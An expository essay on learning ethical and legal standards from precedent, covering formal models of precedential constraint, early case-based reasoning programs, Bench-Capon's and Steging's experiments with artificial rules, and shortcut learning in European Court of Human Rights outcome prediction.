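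A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks U above V and also V above U. A court may decide a new case for one side on a particular holding only if adding that decision keeps the collection consistent. If no available holding allows a decision for one side, the court must decide for the other.

To see how the models differ, suppose an ethics board hears a complaint about a man who broke a promise. He had made the promise explicitly (p1), the other person had relied on it (p2), and he broke it because of an emergency (d1). The board holds that he acted wrongly because he had promised explicitly. Here X is {p1, p2, d1} and R is {p1}, so the board has ranked {p1} above {d1}.

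The next case has an explicit promise and an emergency, but nobody relied on the promise. To excuse the promise-breaker, the board would have to cite the emergency, because no other factor favours him. That would rank {d1} above {p1} and contradict the precedent. Under the reason model, the board must therefore find that he acted wrongly. Under the result model, it can decide either way, because the precedent included reliance and the new case does not.

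Now suppose he also offered compensation (d2). In the precedent, the promise was weighed only against an emergency, so the board can excuse him by citing the compensation, alone or together with the emergency, but still not by citing the emergency alone. It can also find that he acted wrongly, so the case is open under the reason model. The case is also open under the result model, because reliance is still missing and the offer of compensation is a further difference from the precedent.

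The holding the board chooses affects how it must decide later cases. If it excuses him because of the compensation alone, it must also excuse someone who breaks an explicit promise and offers compensation without any emergency. If it cites both the compensation and the emergency, it can still decide that later case either way.

*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, by Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon (2012), reconciles the reason model with the traditional idea that precedents bind through rules, provided that those rules allow exceptions. Horty later proved that the model permits the same decisions as a common view of legal precedent, under which a court may narrow an earlier court's rule if the narrower version still supports every past outcome that relied on the original. Training on cases therefore differs less from training on a constitution than it seems to, at least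 for cases with clear holdings.

### What a holding adds to an outcome

In the promise example, both models start from the same facts and outcome. They give different results in the second case only because the reason model also uses the holding. Someone who knew the facts and outcome but not the holding could not tell whether the board had based its decision on the promise, on the other person's reliance on it, or on both. The precedent settles the second case only if the promise was enough by itself.

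*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every holding contains all the factors for the winner. Ignoring the court's stated reasons therefore means reading each precedent as narrowly as possible. The four factors in the example have sixteen combinations, and the precedent settles four of them under the reason model but only two under the result model. Each of the winner's factors that the court leaves out of its holding doubles the number of combinations that the precedent settles. If five factors favoured the winner and the holding mentions one, the reason model settles sixteen times as many combinations as the result model.

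Stated reasons therefore contain information that outcomes lack, and a learner that sees only outcomes would need more cases to recover it. This assumes that later courts respect the reasons as stated, but Mullins shows that they sometimes do not. A later board might decide that reliance was essential to the first decision, although the first board never said so. The precedent's holding would then become {p1, p2}, and the precedent would no longer settle the second case.

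Real courts do reinterpret earlier holdings. Under the doctrine of common employment, English employers were once not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading its earlier decisions as covering only employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts could always reinterpret holdings in this way, the reason model would reduce to the result model, and stated reasons would add nothing. He answers that reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification and should face further constraints.

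Another possible reply is that the later board has only distinguished the precedent, by treating the absence of reliance as a new factor in favour of the promise-breaker. Mullins doubts that this always works, because an absence is often neutral. Bribing an employee counts against a defendant, for example, but not bribing one doesn't count in the defendant's favour. A record may also omit reliance only because nobody asked about it. Training a model on court opinions raises both problems. An old opinion doesn't show whether later courts have narrowed its holding, and a fact missing from the text may not have been missing from the events.

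### Programs that reasoned about ethics

Bruce McLaren, who also worked with Ashley, applied these methods to ethics in a way that resembles casuistry. Their program Truth-Teller (1995) compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. It listed which reasons for and against telling applied in both cases, which were stronger in one, and which applied in only one. It did not decide what anyone should do. Five professional ethicists graded twenty of its comparisons from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. The averages were slightly above 6, while two comparisons written by people averaged about 8.

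McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used published decisions by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board applies a code with very general provisions, such as the duty to put public safety first. McLaren noticed that the board rarely defines these provisions, but gives them meaning by connecting them to particular facts in case after case. SIROCCO stored those connections. A person first had to rewrite each new case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program then found past cases with similar sequences and suggested which precedents and provisions were relevant.

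McLaren tested SIROCCO by comparing its suggestions with the board's citations. SIROCCO did significantly better than a program that searched the cases' full text, but it missed much of what the board cited. This suggests that the structure of events contains information about relevance that shared words do not. McLaren deliberately left the verdict to people.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to learn the principle behind the verdicts. Their program MedEthEx (2006) dealt with patients who refuse a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. People rated each option from −2 to 2 on how far it violated or satisfied three duties: to respect autonomy, avoid harm and do good. MedEthEx then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits the examples.

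The program learned from four cases that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or mean a severe loss of benefit. The dilemma has eighteen possible versions in this scheme, and the Andersons reported that the principle gave the right answer in the other fourteen. The program did generalise from very few cases, but the ratings made this much easier. A refused blood transfusion and a refused course of antibiotics might receive the same numbers, so the program never had to ignore the differences between them and had almost no surface patterns to learn.

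The Andersons' later program GenEth did not need a fixed list of duties. If two cases had identical ratings but opposite verdicts, the program detected the contradiction, and an ethicist had to add a new feature or a finer scale. Five ethicists later answered 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in several fields, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, matched GenEth's. Some questions came from the program's training cases, so this figure partly measures whether the ethicists agreed with the people who had trained it. The check for contradictions may be GenEth's most useful idea for larger collections because it can show that a relevant feature is missing, although a person still has to work out what the feature is.

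### Can a model find the factors itself?

All these programs relied on people to turn a story into dimensions, factors, events or ratings, and this was their main practical weakness. Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, wrote that the work of representing cases by hand was slowing the development of these systems. Their program SMILE tried to find factors in legal opinions. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (2009) combined SMILE with issue-based prediction, so that a program could go from a written description of the facts to a predicted outcome. SMILE was considerably worse at finding factors than issue-based prediction was at reasoning with them.

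Recent proposals for AI alignment still depend on experts. For their case repository, Feng and colleagues held six workshops in which 20 legal experts chose the features to vary.

A language model trained on raw decisions has to learn the factors without such help. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs that three small open models represent CATO's 26 factors internally. They used other models to write almost 8,000 passages of two to four sentences, most of which expressed one factor. A person checked 220 of the passages and agreed with the labels on 217. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

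The classifiers scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect, so the experiment cannot show whether the models recognise the legal fact or only the wording that usually expresses it. For example, if a passage says that a company "kept the specifications on a shared drive with no access controls", the last four words may be enough to identify the factor.

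Zhang and Ashley also looked for single internal features that could detect a factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was best at detecting both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". A model that relied on this feature alone might confuse the possibility of reverse-engineering with the act. The researchers suggest testing passages in which the legal facts change but the wording barely does, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. They also note that information in a model's activations may not affect its answers, and that checking this would require experiments that strengthen or suppress particular features. Real opinions would be a harder test because they contain many factors and disputed facts.

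Finding the factors is only part of the task. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could distinguish cases when given the factors. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and gave the models CATO's hierarchy. The models had to list all the distinctions, then judge whether a particular distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, and finally find every significant distinction, meaning one that the lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay. A separate program worked out the correct answers from formal rules.

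All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored between 65% and 92% when asked about the role of a particular distinction, and between 11% and 34% when asked to find all the significant ones. On these two harder tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 79% and 34% with reasoning, and 30% and 0% without it.

In one example, the defendant had won the precedent, but the new case had an extra factor for the plaintiff because the two companies' products were identical. The model gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified this as a significant distinction. It did not account for the invasive techniques that the defendant in the precedent had used to get the information. That factor supported the same wider issue, and the defendant had still won, so the difference could be downplayed.

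Strict marking partly explains the low scores on the last task, since one mistake in the list makes the whole answer wrong. It may explain most of the drop for Qwen3. If Qwen3 judged each distinction correctly 79% of the time and a pair had four distinctions, it would get all four right in about 38% of cases, close to its actual score. Strict marking does not explain the result for GPT-5, which judged individual distinctions correctly 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get about 52% of lists right even if every pair had eight distinctions, the maximum, but it scored no higher than Qwen3. The comparison is rough because the researchers designed separate cases for each task.

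The models in the experiment date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The results are therefore a better guide to which tasks are difficult than to what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues also found that models usually reasoned for longer when they were wrong. GPT-5, for instance, used 45% more tokens on its wrong answers about individual distinctions than on its correct ones. The longer reasoning did not necessarily cause the errors, since harder problems would produce both.

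The models received the factors and the hierarchy, so the experiment tested whether they could apply an explicit theory of relevance, not whether they could learn one from decisions. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) studied that kind of learning by training neural networks on invented cases decided by an invented rule, which avoids the difficulties of legal language.

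## Experiments on artificial cases whose rule is known

Steging and colleagues built on a much older experiment by Bench-Capon. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), he asked whether a neural network could learn to decide legal claims from past decisions alone, and whether anyone could then tell what rule it had learned. He made up the law himself because nobody can check whether a network has learned the right rule when the rule is uncertain. This also let him generate as many decided claims as he wanted, with facts and outcomes but no reasons, and control which conditions the claims failed.

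### A benefit with six conditions

The invented law covers pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant must:

- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient

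Twelve facts determine whether a claim is eligible. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to see whether they would mislead the networks, and they made little difference. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output), on 2,400 claims, half of them eligible. For each condition, he built 200 ineligible claims that were certain to fail it and filled in their other facts at random. On 2,000 new claims, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

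Bench-Capon next took claims that met every other condition and varied only the claimant's age, from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of any age, including small children. Age had some effect in the third network, which was the least accurate of the three, but entitlement began much too early and the gap between men and women was fifteen years instead of five. Distance from the hospital made no difference to any network's answer.

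### How four conditions can do the work of six

The networks could score so well because most ineligible claims failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse. It rejects the 200 claims built to fail that condition and about 500 of the other 1,000 that fail it by chance, or about 700 of the 1,200 ineligible claims. By the same reasoning, a network that checks two conditions rejects about 1,000, one that checks three rejects about 1,125, and one that checks four rejects about 1,175. The last network wrongly approves only about 25 claims and approves every eligible one, so it gets about 2,375 of 2,400 right, or just over 98.95%.

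Bench-Capon's assumption that random facts fail a condition half the time understates how often they fail. For example, 26 of the 32 possible contribution records fail the contribution condition. In the data Steging and colleagues generated, ineligible claims failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, so a network that ignored age and distance could still score about 99.8%.

To expose the missing conditions, Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored about 83%, so the networks had not fully learned the other four either.

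He then retrained the networks on claims of this kind. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two learned well. The network with one hidden layer improved from 72.25% to 97.91% on the single-failure claims. It now put the start of entitlement at about 45 for women and 50 for men, fifteen years too early for both but with the correct five-year gap. It also correctly counted distance in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients. Its score on the original test was still 99.25%, so that test did not detect the change in its rule.

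Looking inside a network could not reliably replace these tests. Bench-Capon ran one in reverse, from outcome to facts, to see which facts went with entitlement. Being a spouse was clearly linked to it, but two irrelevant facts ranked above the claimant's sex, and distance had almost no link. Living far away helps one group of claimants and hurts the other, so its average effect is close to zero. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, found a similar problem with SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for estimating how much each feature affects a model's output. The tools showed which features mattered, but a network could use the right features and still apply the wrong rule. Comparing the facts a model relies on with those experts mark as relevant could miss the same error.

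### More cases or better-chosen cases

The 1993 networks were small, and 2,400 cases is not many, so the result might have been a product of its time. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 claims. They also built dedicated test sets for the two troublesome conditions, in which only age and sex, or only distance and type of patient, determine the outcome. These are the average scores of the networks with one hidden layer over 50 runs:

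| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A network that rejected every claim would score 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test, so the networks learned only a little about either condition from twenty times as much ordinary data. Changing the mixture of cases helped far more. A network trained on 2,400 single-failure claims learned both conditions better than one trained on 50,000 ordinary claims. But the network trained on ordinary claims scored higher on the ordinary test, 99.80% to 96.13%, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the network that had learned the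 conditions less well.

The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and all the irrelevant facts, networks with two or three hidden layers scored 98% or more on both dedicated tests, even with ordinary training. In the full version, the other conditions already explained so many of the refusals that learning these two would have improved the networks' accuracy only slightly.

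It is hard to say whether a real precedent corpus contains enough informative cases. Bench-Capon pointed out that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real claims that are refused may fail on one or two conditions, and by a small margin. He was wary of relying on this, because it assumes that claimants understand the rules. Court cases may be selected in the same way, and a model could learn from borderline disputes where each condition begins and ends.

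### Dutch tort law and the right to a fair trial

Steging and colleagues also used a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Their version has ten yes-or-no facts, giving 1,024 possible cases, 112 of which carry a duty to pay. One of the five conditions for that duty is imputability, meaning the act must be attributable to the person, for example because they were at fault. Networks trained on every possible case were perfect or nearly so, but a simple table of answers would have done as well.

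The more realistic test used 500 training cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities. The networks then scored 98% to 99% on ordinary test cases and 91% to 94% on a separate test of imputability. A network could score 87.5% on the imputability test by always finding a duty to pay, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. Steging and colleagues report that when the act was not imputable, the networks wrongly found a duty 87.5% of the time. Their accuracy figures imply an error rate closer to two-thirds, but at either rate the networks largely ignored whether the act was imputable.

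The make-up of the training set explains why. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 such cases would contain about four of those 16, and in all the others another condition explains the outcome. A simple rule can therefore be hard to learn from decisions if it rarely determines the outcome by itself.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij moved closer to the conditions of real case law. They generated cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 factors and five issues, and there is a violation only if the applicant succeeds on all five issues. After ordinary training on 5,000 cases, a network scored 99.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it scored 93.1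 and 94.9 on dedicated tests of the two most complicated issues. Training on cases in which the applicant failed on exactly one issue raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and this time the ordinary score also improved slightly.

Contrastive cases helped most when the training set was small. They still helped when the researchers blanked out some of the facts or reversed up to about 30% of them, although errors in real records are unlikely to be random. Contrastive cases therefore seem useful even when records are imperfect. Where nobody knows the conditions well enough to construct such cases, developers could use courts' stated reasons to find decisions that the court said depended on a single ground.

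### Guarini's networks and particularism

Distance counts for a claim to Bench-Capon's benefit in some cases and against it in others, as Dancy thought moral reasons can. Dancy also suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini examined this idea with a network that classified acts as permissible or impermissible. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with a particular motive or consequence, such as self-defence or the suffering of many innocent people.

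Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network received each case one phrase at a time, and it learned much better when it also received verdicts on parts of the case. Some networks could not learn at all from verdicts on whole cases.

Some cases followed a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a kidnapped person wakes up connected to a violinist who needs their kidneys to survive. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to escape such a burden, but impermissible to kill to escape one. The network gave these verdicts in all 66 test cases of the two types. One explanation is that it had learned "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole, which would fit a strong form of particularism.

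Guarini tested this by presenting the parts separately. The network classified the bare statement that Jack kills Jill as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless symbol and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that the two features counted separately and in opposite directions. He took this to mean that the network contained contributory standards, which fix the direction in which a feature counts but let its strength vary with the other facts. By one statistical measure, the network's internal representation of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although its final output was "impermissible".

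In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini had already used similar networks to question whether such networks support Dancy's position. His criticism is persuasive about the networks, since a system may learn something very like moral rules even if nobody programmed them in. It is much weaker as an argument about ethics, because Guarini chose the labels. The simplified version of the hospital benefit shows that a network can also learn a feature that reverses direction if the labels follow that pattern.

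### Artificial rules for language models

All these networks started with random weights and were trained on lists of numbers, so they had no prior information linking age to pensions. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about pensions, and might predict that the benefit has an age limit before it is trained on any claims. Written decisions also tend to explain why a claim failed. If each refusal had included a ground, such as "the claimant is only 58", the ordinary training set would have contained much of the information that Bench-Capon had to add by redesigning it. His results may therefore exaggerate how easily a language model trained on reasoned decisions would miss a whole condition.

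In another respect, the artificial cases were too easy. The 52 irrelevant facts were random, so they correlated with the outcome only by chance, whereas irrelevant details in real decisions often correlate with it systematically. The networks mostly failed by leaving out conditions, which is different from learning a misleading pattern in the wording. The experiments show that a network can reach high accuracy with a wrong rule, but not how often this happens in large models trained on prose.

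*Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models learned to follow these weights and could partly describe what they had learned. The weights they reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that guided their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people prefer does not explain the result.

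This is good evidence that a language model can learn a standard from outcomes alone and put some of it into words. But the standard was a weighted sum, which is the easiest kind. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and compares the weights the researchers tried to teach, the weights that best describe the model's choices, and the weights the model reports. The distinction matters for case-based training because a model could accurately describe a rule it had learned badly.

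More complicated rules are harder to recover. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), language models received examples that followed a rule, such as whether a sequence reads the same backwards. Standard methods often fitted the examples without finding the rule. Having a model propose explicit rules as computer programs and checking them against the examples worked much better. With tools for testing and debugging, this method was 100% accurate on 10 of 13 tasks. Similarly, a model might write down the holding behind a group of precedents, which could then be tested on the remaining precedents. However, someone would first have to put the facts into a precise form, as with HYPO.

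Even a model that has the right rule may apply it badly. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested models on puzzles whose prompt told them to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. In the simplest puzzles, each new witness accuses the one before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77% of these, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved all 75 that it received. o1-preview sometimes used a shortcut, noticing that the first witness is credible whenever the number of witnesses is odd. This works for a single chain of accusations but fails when several people accuse the same witness. On 262 puzzles that included such branches and that at least one of two other models had failed, o1-preview scored 91.6%. These models are now about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about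 current ones.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, applied contrastive training to a small language model that their company, AltSlate Labs, uses to choose between actions. The model receives a situation and a written policy, such as releasing a payment unless the request is past the deadline. The researchers trained it on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, which changes the correct action. On new artificial rules, the share of pairs in which it got both situations right rose from 30% to 98.7%. However, the policy stayed the same within each pair, so the model might have learned a pattern in the templates instead of using the policy. A better test, which the researchers have not yet run, would change the policy and keep the situation the same.

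The improvement did not clearly carry over to insurance, policy and contract questions written by people. On 36 short questions the model scored 50% both before and after the contrastive training, and on 29 harder ones it got two more right. Replacing some of the artificial examples with real questions about privacy policies lowered its scores on two sets of contract questions by 9 and 16 percentage points. The model's design is probably part of the problem, because it saves time by processing the possible actions separately from the policy and the situation. A slower version that processed all three together scored 86% on the short questions without any contrastive training.

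## What models learn when they predict real court decisions

Real court judgments contain misleading patterns in wording that artificial cases lack, so they can show whether models pick up those patterns. Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's outcome from a text describing the case. Much of the research on it uses the European Court of Human Rights, to which people apply when they believe a state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court publishes its judgments online in a fixed structure, with separate sections for the procedure, the facts, the legal arguments and the decision. Researchers can therefore give a model only the facts and compare its prediction with the court's decision.

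### Early predictions

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict court decisions from text alone. It used 584 cases about three rights: freedom from torture and inhuman treatment, a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program counted common words and phrases, grouped those that tended to occur in the same cases into topics, and learned a weight for each. The best version was right 79% of the time.

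Some of the weights made legal sense. For example, topics about states that fail to enforce their own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of the right to a fair trial, which matches the court's case law. Such a weight helps to predict which kinds of complaint succeed, but not which of two complaints about unenforced judgments should succeed.

Predictions based on the court's account of the circumstances were 76% accurate, compared with 62% for those based on its legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues cautiously took this as support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and much less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no separate section of legal argument, so the program often had no text to use when predicting from legal arguments.

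A group at the University of Groningen extended the method to nine Convention rights and removed the legal arguments. According to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, some passages of argument in the 2016 data had still referred to the outcome. The Groningen program was right 75% of the time, again on equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Chen (2018) objected that always answering "violation" would be right in about 80% of the court's published cases. The same answer would score only 50% on the balanced cases, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but an accuracy figure means little without the proportion of each outcome.

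The program did worse on cases decided after the ones it was trained on. For the three rights with the most data, its accuracy averaged 77% when the researchers mixed cases from all years. When they trained it on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, the averages fell to between 58% and 68%, and prediction was harder when the gap was longer. The ten-year gap also left far fewer training cases, so the passage of time does not explain the whole drop. But the meaning of a right such as respect for "correspondence" has changed with technology. A judge who understands why the Convention protects letters can extend the protection to email, while a program that has learned which words accompany violations may have no basis for doing so.

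The group also gave the program only the surnames of the judges on each panel, and it still predicted 65% of the outcomes correctly. A judge from the accused state always sits on the panel, so the surnames reveal which state the complaint was against, and they also hint at when the court decided it. The program was given only each panel's decision, not its members' votes, so the result is not good evidence that the judges' personalities decided the cases. Place names in the text carried similar information to the surnames. For the right to life, "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases that counted most towards a prediction of a violation.

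Some states lose more often than others, so clues to a state's identity help a forecaster predict outcomes. A judge may not use them, because which state is accused has no bearing on whether it violated someone's rights. A model that relies on such clues is a problem for values training, even if its predictions are very accurate.

Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions also depend heavily on information other than legal reasoning. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) reviews the best-known attempt, in which Daniel Katz and colleagues (2017) predicted about 28,000 decisions and 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015. Using only information available before each decision, their program got 70.2% of the outcomes and 71.9% of the votes right, but over the most recent century it beat a simple baseline by only about 5%. It worked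 from features that people had coded for each case, so it did not have to find the relevant facts in a text.

### Facts written in hindsight

Katz and colleagues forecast court decisions, which most research on legal judgment prediction does not do. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) explain in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* that Medvedeva and two co-authors later separated three tasks. In outcome identification, a program finds the verdict in the full judgment, and a keyword search is often enough. In outcome categorisation, it sorts finished judgments by outcome with the verdict removed. In outcome forecasting, it predicts the outcome using only information from before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues could identify only four studies that forecast court decisions, including one of their own.

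T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the European Court's fact sections during the proceedings and finalise them only after the judges have decided. The staff may therefore emphasise facts that support the verdict, as the pharmacists' board might, so the sections may be less suitable for forecasting than they look.

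Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might tailor its account of the facts to fit the outcome. They thought the danger was limited because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, and the parties rarely dispute its summary. Both points make outright distortion less likely, but even in an accurate summary, the court's choice of which facts to include can reveal the outcome.

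The court also produces documents that allow a fairer test. For some complaints, it sends the accused government a summary of the applicant's account and questions to answer, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues matched these summaries to the final judgments in the same cases and trained programs on each kind of document. Forecasting outcomes from the early summaries was much harder than categorising the finished judgments. Besides hindsight, one reason may be that the early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in the final judgment also include the government's.

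They also describe research by Branting and others in which programs predicted whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. Using the text of the complaints, the best F1 score was 0.52. A perfect F1 score is 1, and a model scores high only if it finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. Staff had already done part of the legal work by assigning codes to each complaint on arrival, and adding those codes raised the score to 0.70.

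Readers do not easily spot the clues in fact sections. Mumford and colleagues paid 41 final-year students to read the facts of fair-trial cases and say whether the court had found a violation. They were right 51% of the time, less than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "violation". Students who had studied the Convention or worked on its fair-trial cases scored 48%, and computer science students with no legal training scored 49%.

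An ordinary reader evidently cannot tell the outcome from the facts. The programs had an advantage because they trained on hundreds or thousands of decided cases, whereas the students saw the verdicts in only eight. From so many cases, a program could learn the court's real tendencies, which a student could not know. It could also learn patterns no reader would think to look for.

### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

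T.Y.S.S and colleagues found patterns of this second kind in a widely used dataset of about 11,000 cases. Its "no violation" label covers both complaints that the judges rejected on their merits and complaints that they declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible. In almost all of these, the facts begin with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" was therefore a strong sign of "no violation". Low paragraph numbers were also a strong sign, because the numbering in admissible cases starts in the omitted section.

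A neural network trained on this data scored 81.23 out of 100. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.16. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation could also reverse a trained model's prediction.

The researchers then trained a new network without the paragraph numbers, and it scored 82.67, slightly more than the first. Other information in the text was just as predictive, but the first network could score well without learning it because the numbers were available. Bench-Capon's networks had similarly made no use of age and distance when other conditions explained most of the refusals.

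This leak came from merging two kinds of document, so anyone who builds a precedent corpus from several sources risks the same problem. If one ethics board hears mostly serious complaints and another mostly trivial ones, their house styles alone will help a model predict the verdict.

To find less obvious distractions, T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from words and short phrases. They removed the terms the trees used, trained new trees on the rest, and repeated this several times. An expert on the court then marked which of the removed terms had no legal significance. This took the expert much less time than annotating thousands of cases would have. The researchers also counted the length of the facts and the country accused as distractions.

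They removed these signals with adversarial training. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, from which a classifier predicts the outcome. Other classifiers, called discriminators, use the same numbers to predict the country, the text's length and whether it contains distracting words. Training improves the discriminators while adjusting the encoder to make them fail. The encoder minimises L − ΣλₖLₖ, where L is the error in predicting the outcome, Lₖ is the error of the discriminator for distraction k, and λₖ is the weight on that error. If this works perfectly, the numbers no longer contain information about the country, so the prediction cannot depend on it.

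The researchers then checked whether the model relied on the paragraphs that legal experts considered relevant. They used a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, and combined the results for each paragraph. If an expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, they took the model's top five and counted how many were the same. These are the average percentages for four prediction tasks:

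| What the model predicted | Random paragraphs | Ordinary training | Distractions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the state violated any right | 28.22 | 29.73 | 34.48 |
| Which rights the applicant invoked | 36.65 | 39.07 | 44.84 |
| Which rights the state violated | 36.65 | 40.10 | 45.95 |
| Which rights the state violated, given those invoked | 36.65 | 41.36 | 44.91 |

After ordinary training, the models agreed with the experts only slightly more often than random choice would. Removing the distractions raised agreement by about four to six points, while every accuracy score stayed within two points of the original. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate while relying on noticeably different parts of the text.

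Even the improved models disagreed with the experts about more than half the paragraphs. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that the models had partly begun relying on other distractions, which the decision trees could not detect. Some of the disagreement may also come from the experts, since nobody had measured how often two experts would mark the same paragraphs. Each comparison also used only 50 annotated cases.

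### Claims that fail

An applicant may claim that a state has violated two rights, and the court may accept one claim and reject the other. Datasets for predicting violations usually record only the successful claims, so a rejected claim looks the same as one that was never made. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) trained models to predict from the facts of a case which violations the applicant would claim successfully and which they would claim unsuccessfully.

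The best F1 score among the simple models was 75.06 out of 100 on successful claims but only 10.09 on failed claims, below the 11.12 from random guessing. These scores come from two different language models, BERT and a version of BERT trained on legal text, and both did badly on failed claims. A shortage of examples does not explain this. For the right to an effective remedy, the data contained 1,197 failed claims and 1,031 successful ones, yet the simple models did not correctly identify any of the failed claims.

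Successful claims are easier to predict because a model can often identify them from the subject alone. If the facts describe months in an overcrowded cell, the applicant has probably complained of inhuman treatment. Since the court upholds most of the claims it examines in full, the complaint has probably succeeded. The model can predict this without having learned how bad conditions must be to count as inhuman.

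A failed claim tests that knowledge. Its facts were close enough to a violation for a lawyer to argue that there had been one, but the court found none. The single-failure claims exposed the gaps in Bench-Capon's networks for a similar reason. A model with this weakness that trained on the pharmacists' board's decisions might recognise every case about disclosing a customer's illness, but fail to identify when the danger is too slight to justify disclosure.

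Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges usually reject a claim by distinguishing the precedents that favour the applicant. Each failed claim would then differ from successful ones in its own way, so a model would have no typical failure to learn.

They use *Wetjen v. Germany* to illustrate the problem. In that case, the authorities took children away from religious parents who caned them, and the parents claimed a violation of their right to family life. In an earlier case, *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, the court found a violation when a mother had resisted sending her child to a father who had joined an ultra-orthodox religious movement and whom she accused of violence. In another, *Suss v. Germany*, it found no violation when the authorities stopped a divorced father from seeing his daughter because the parents quarrelled during his visits.

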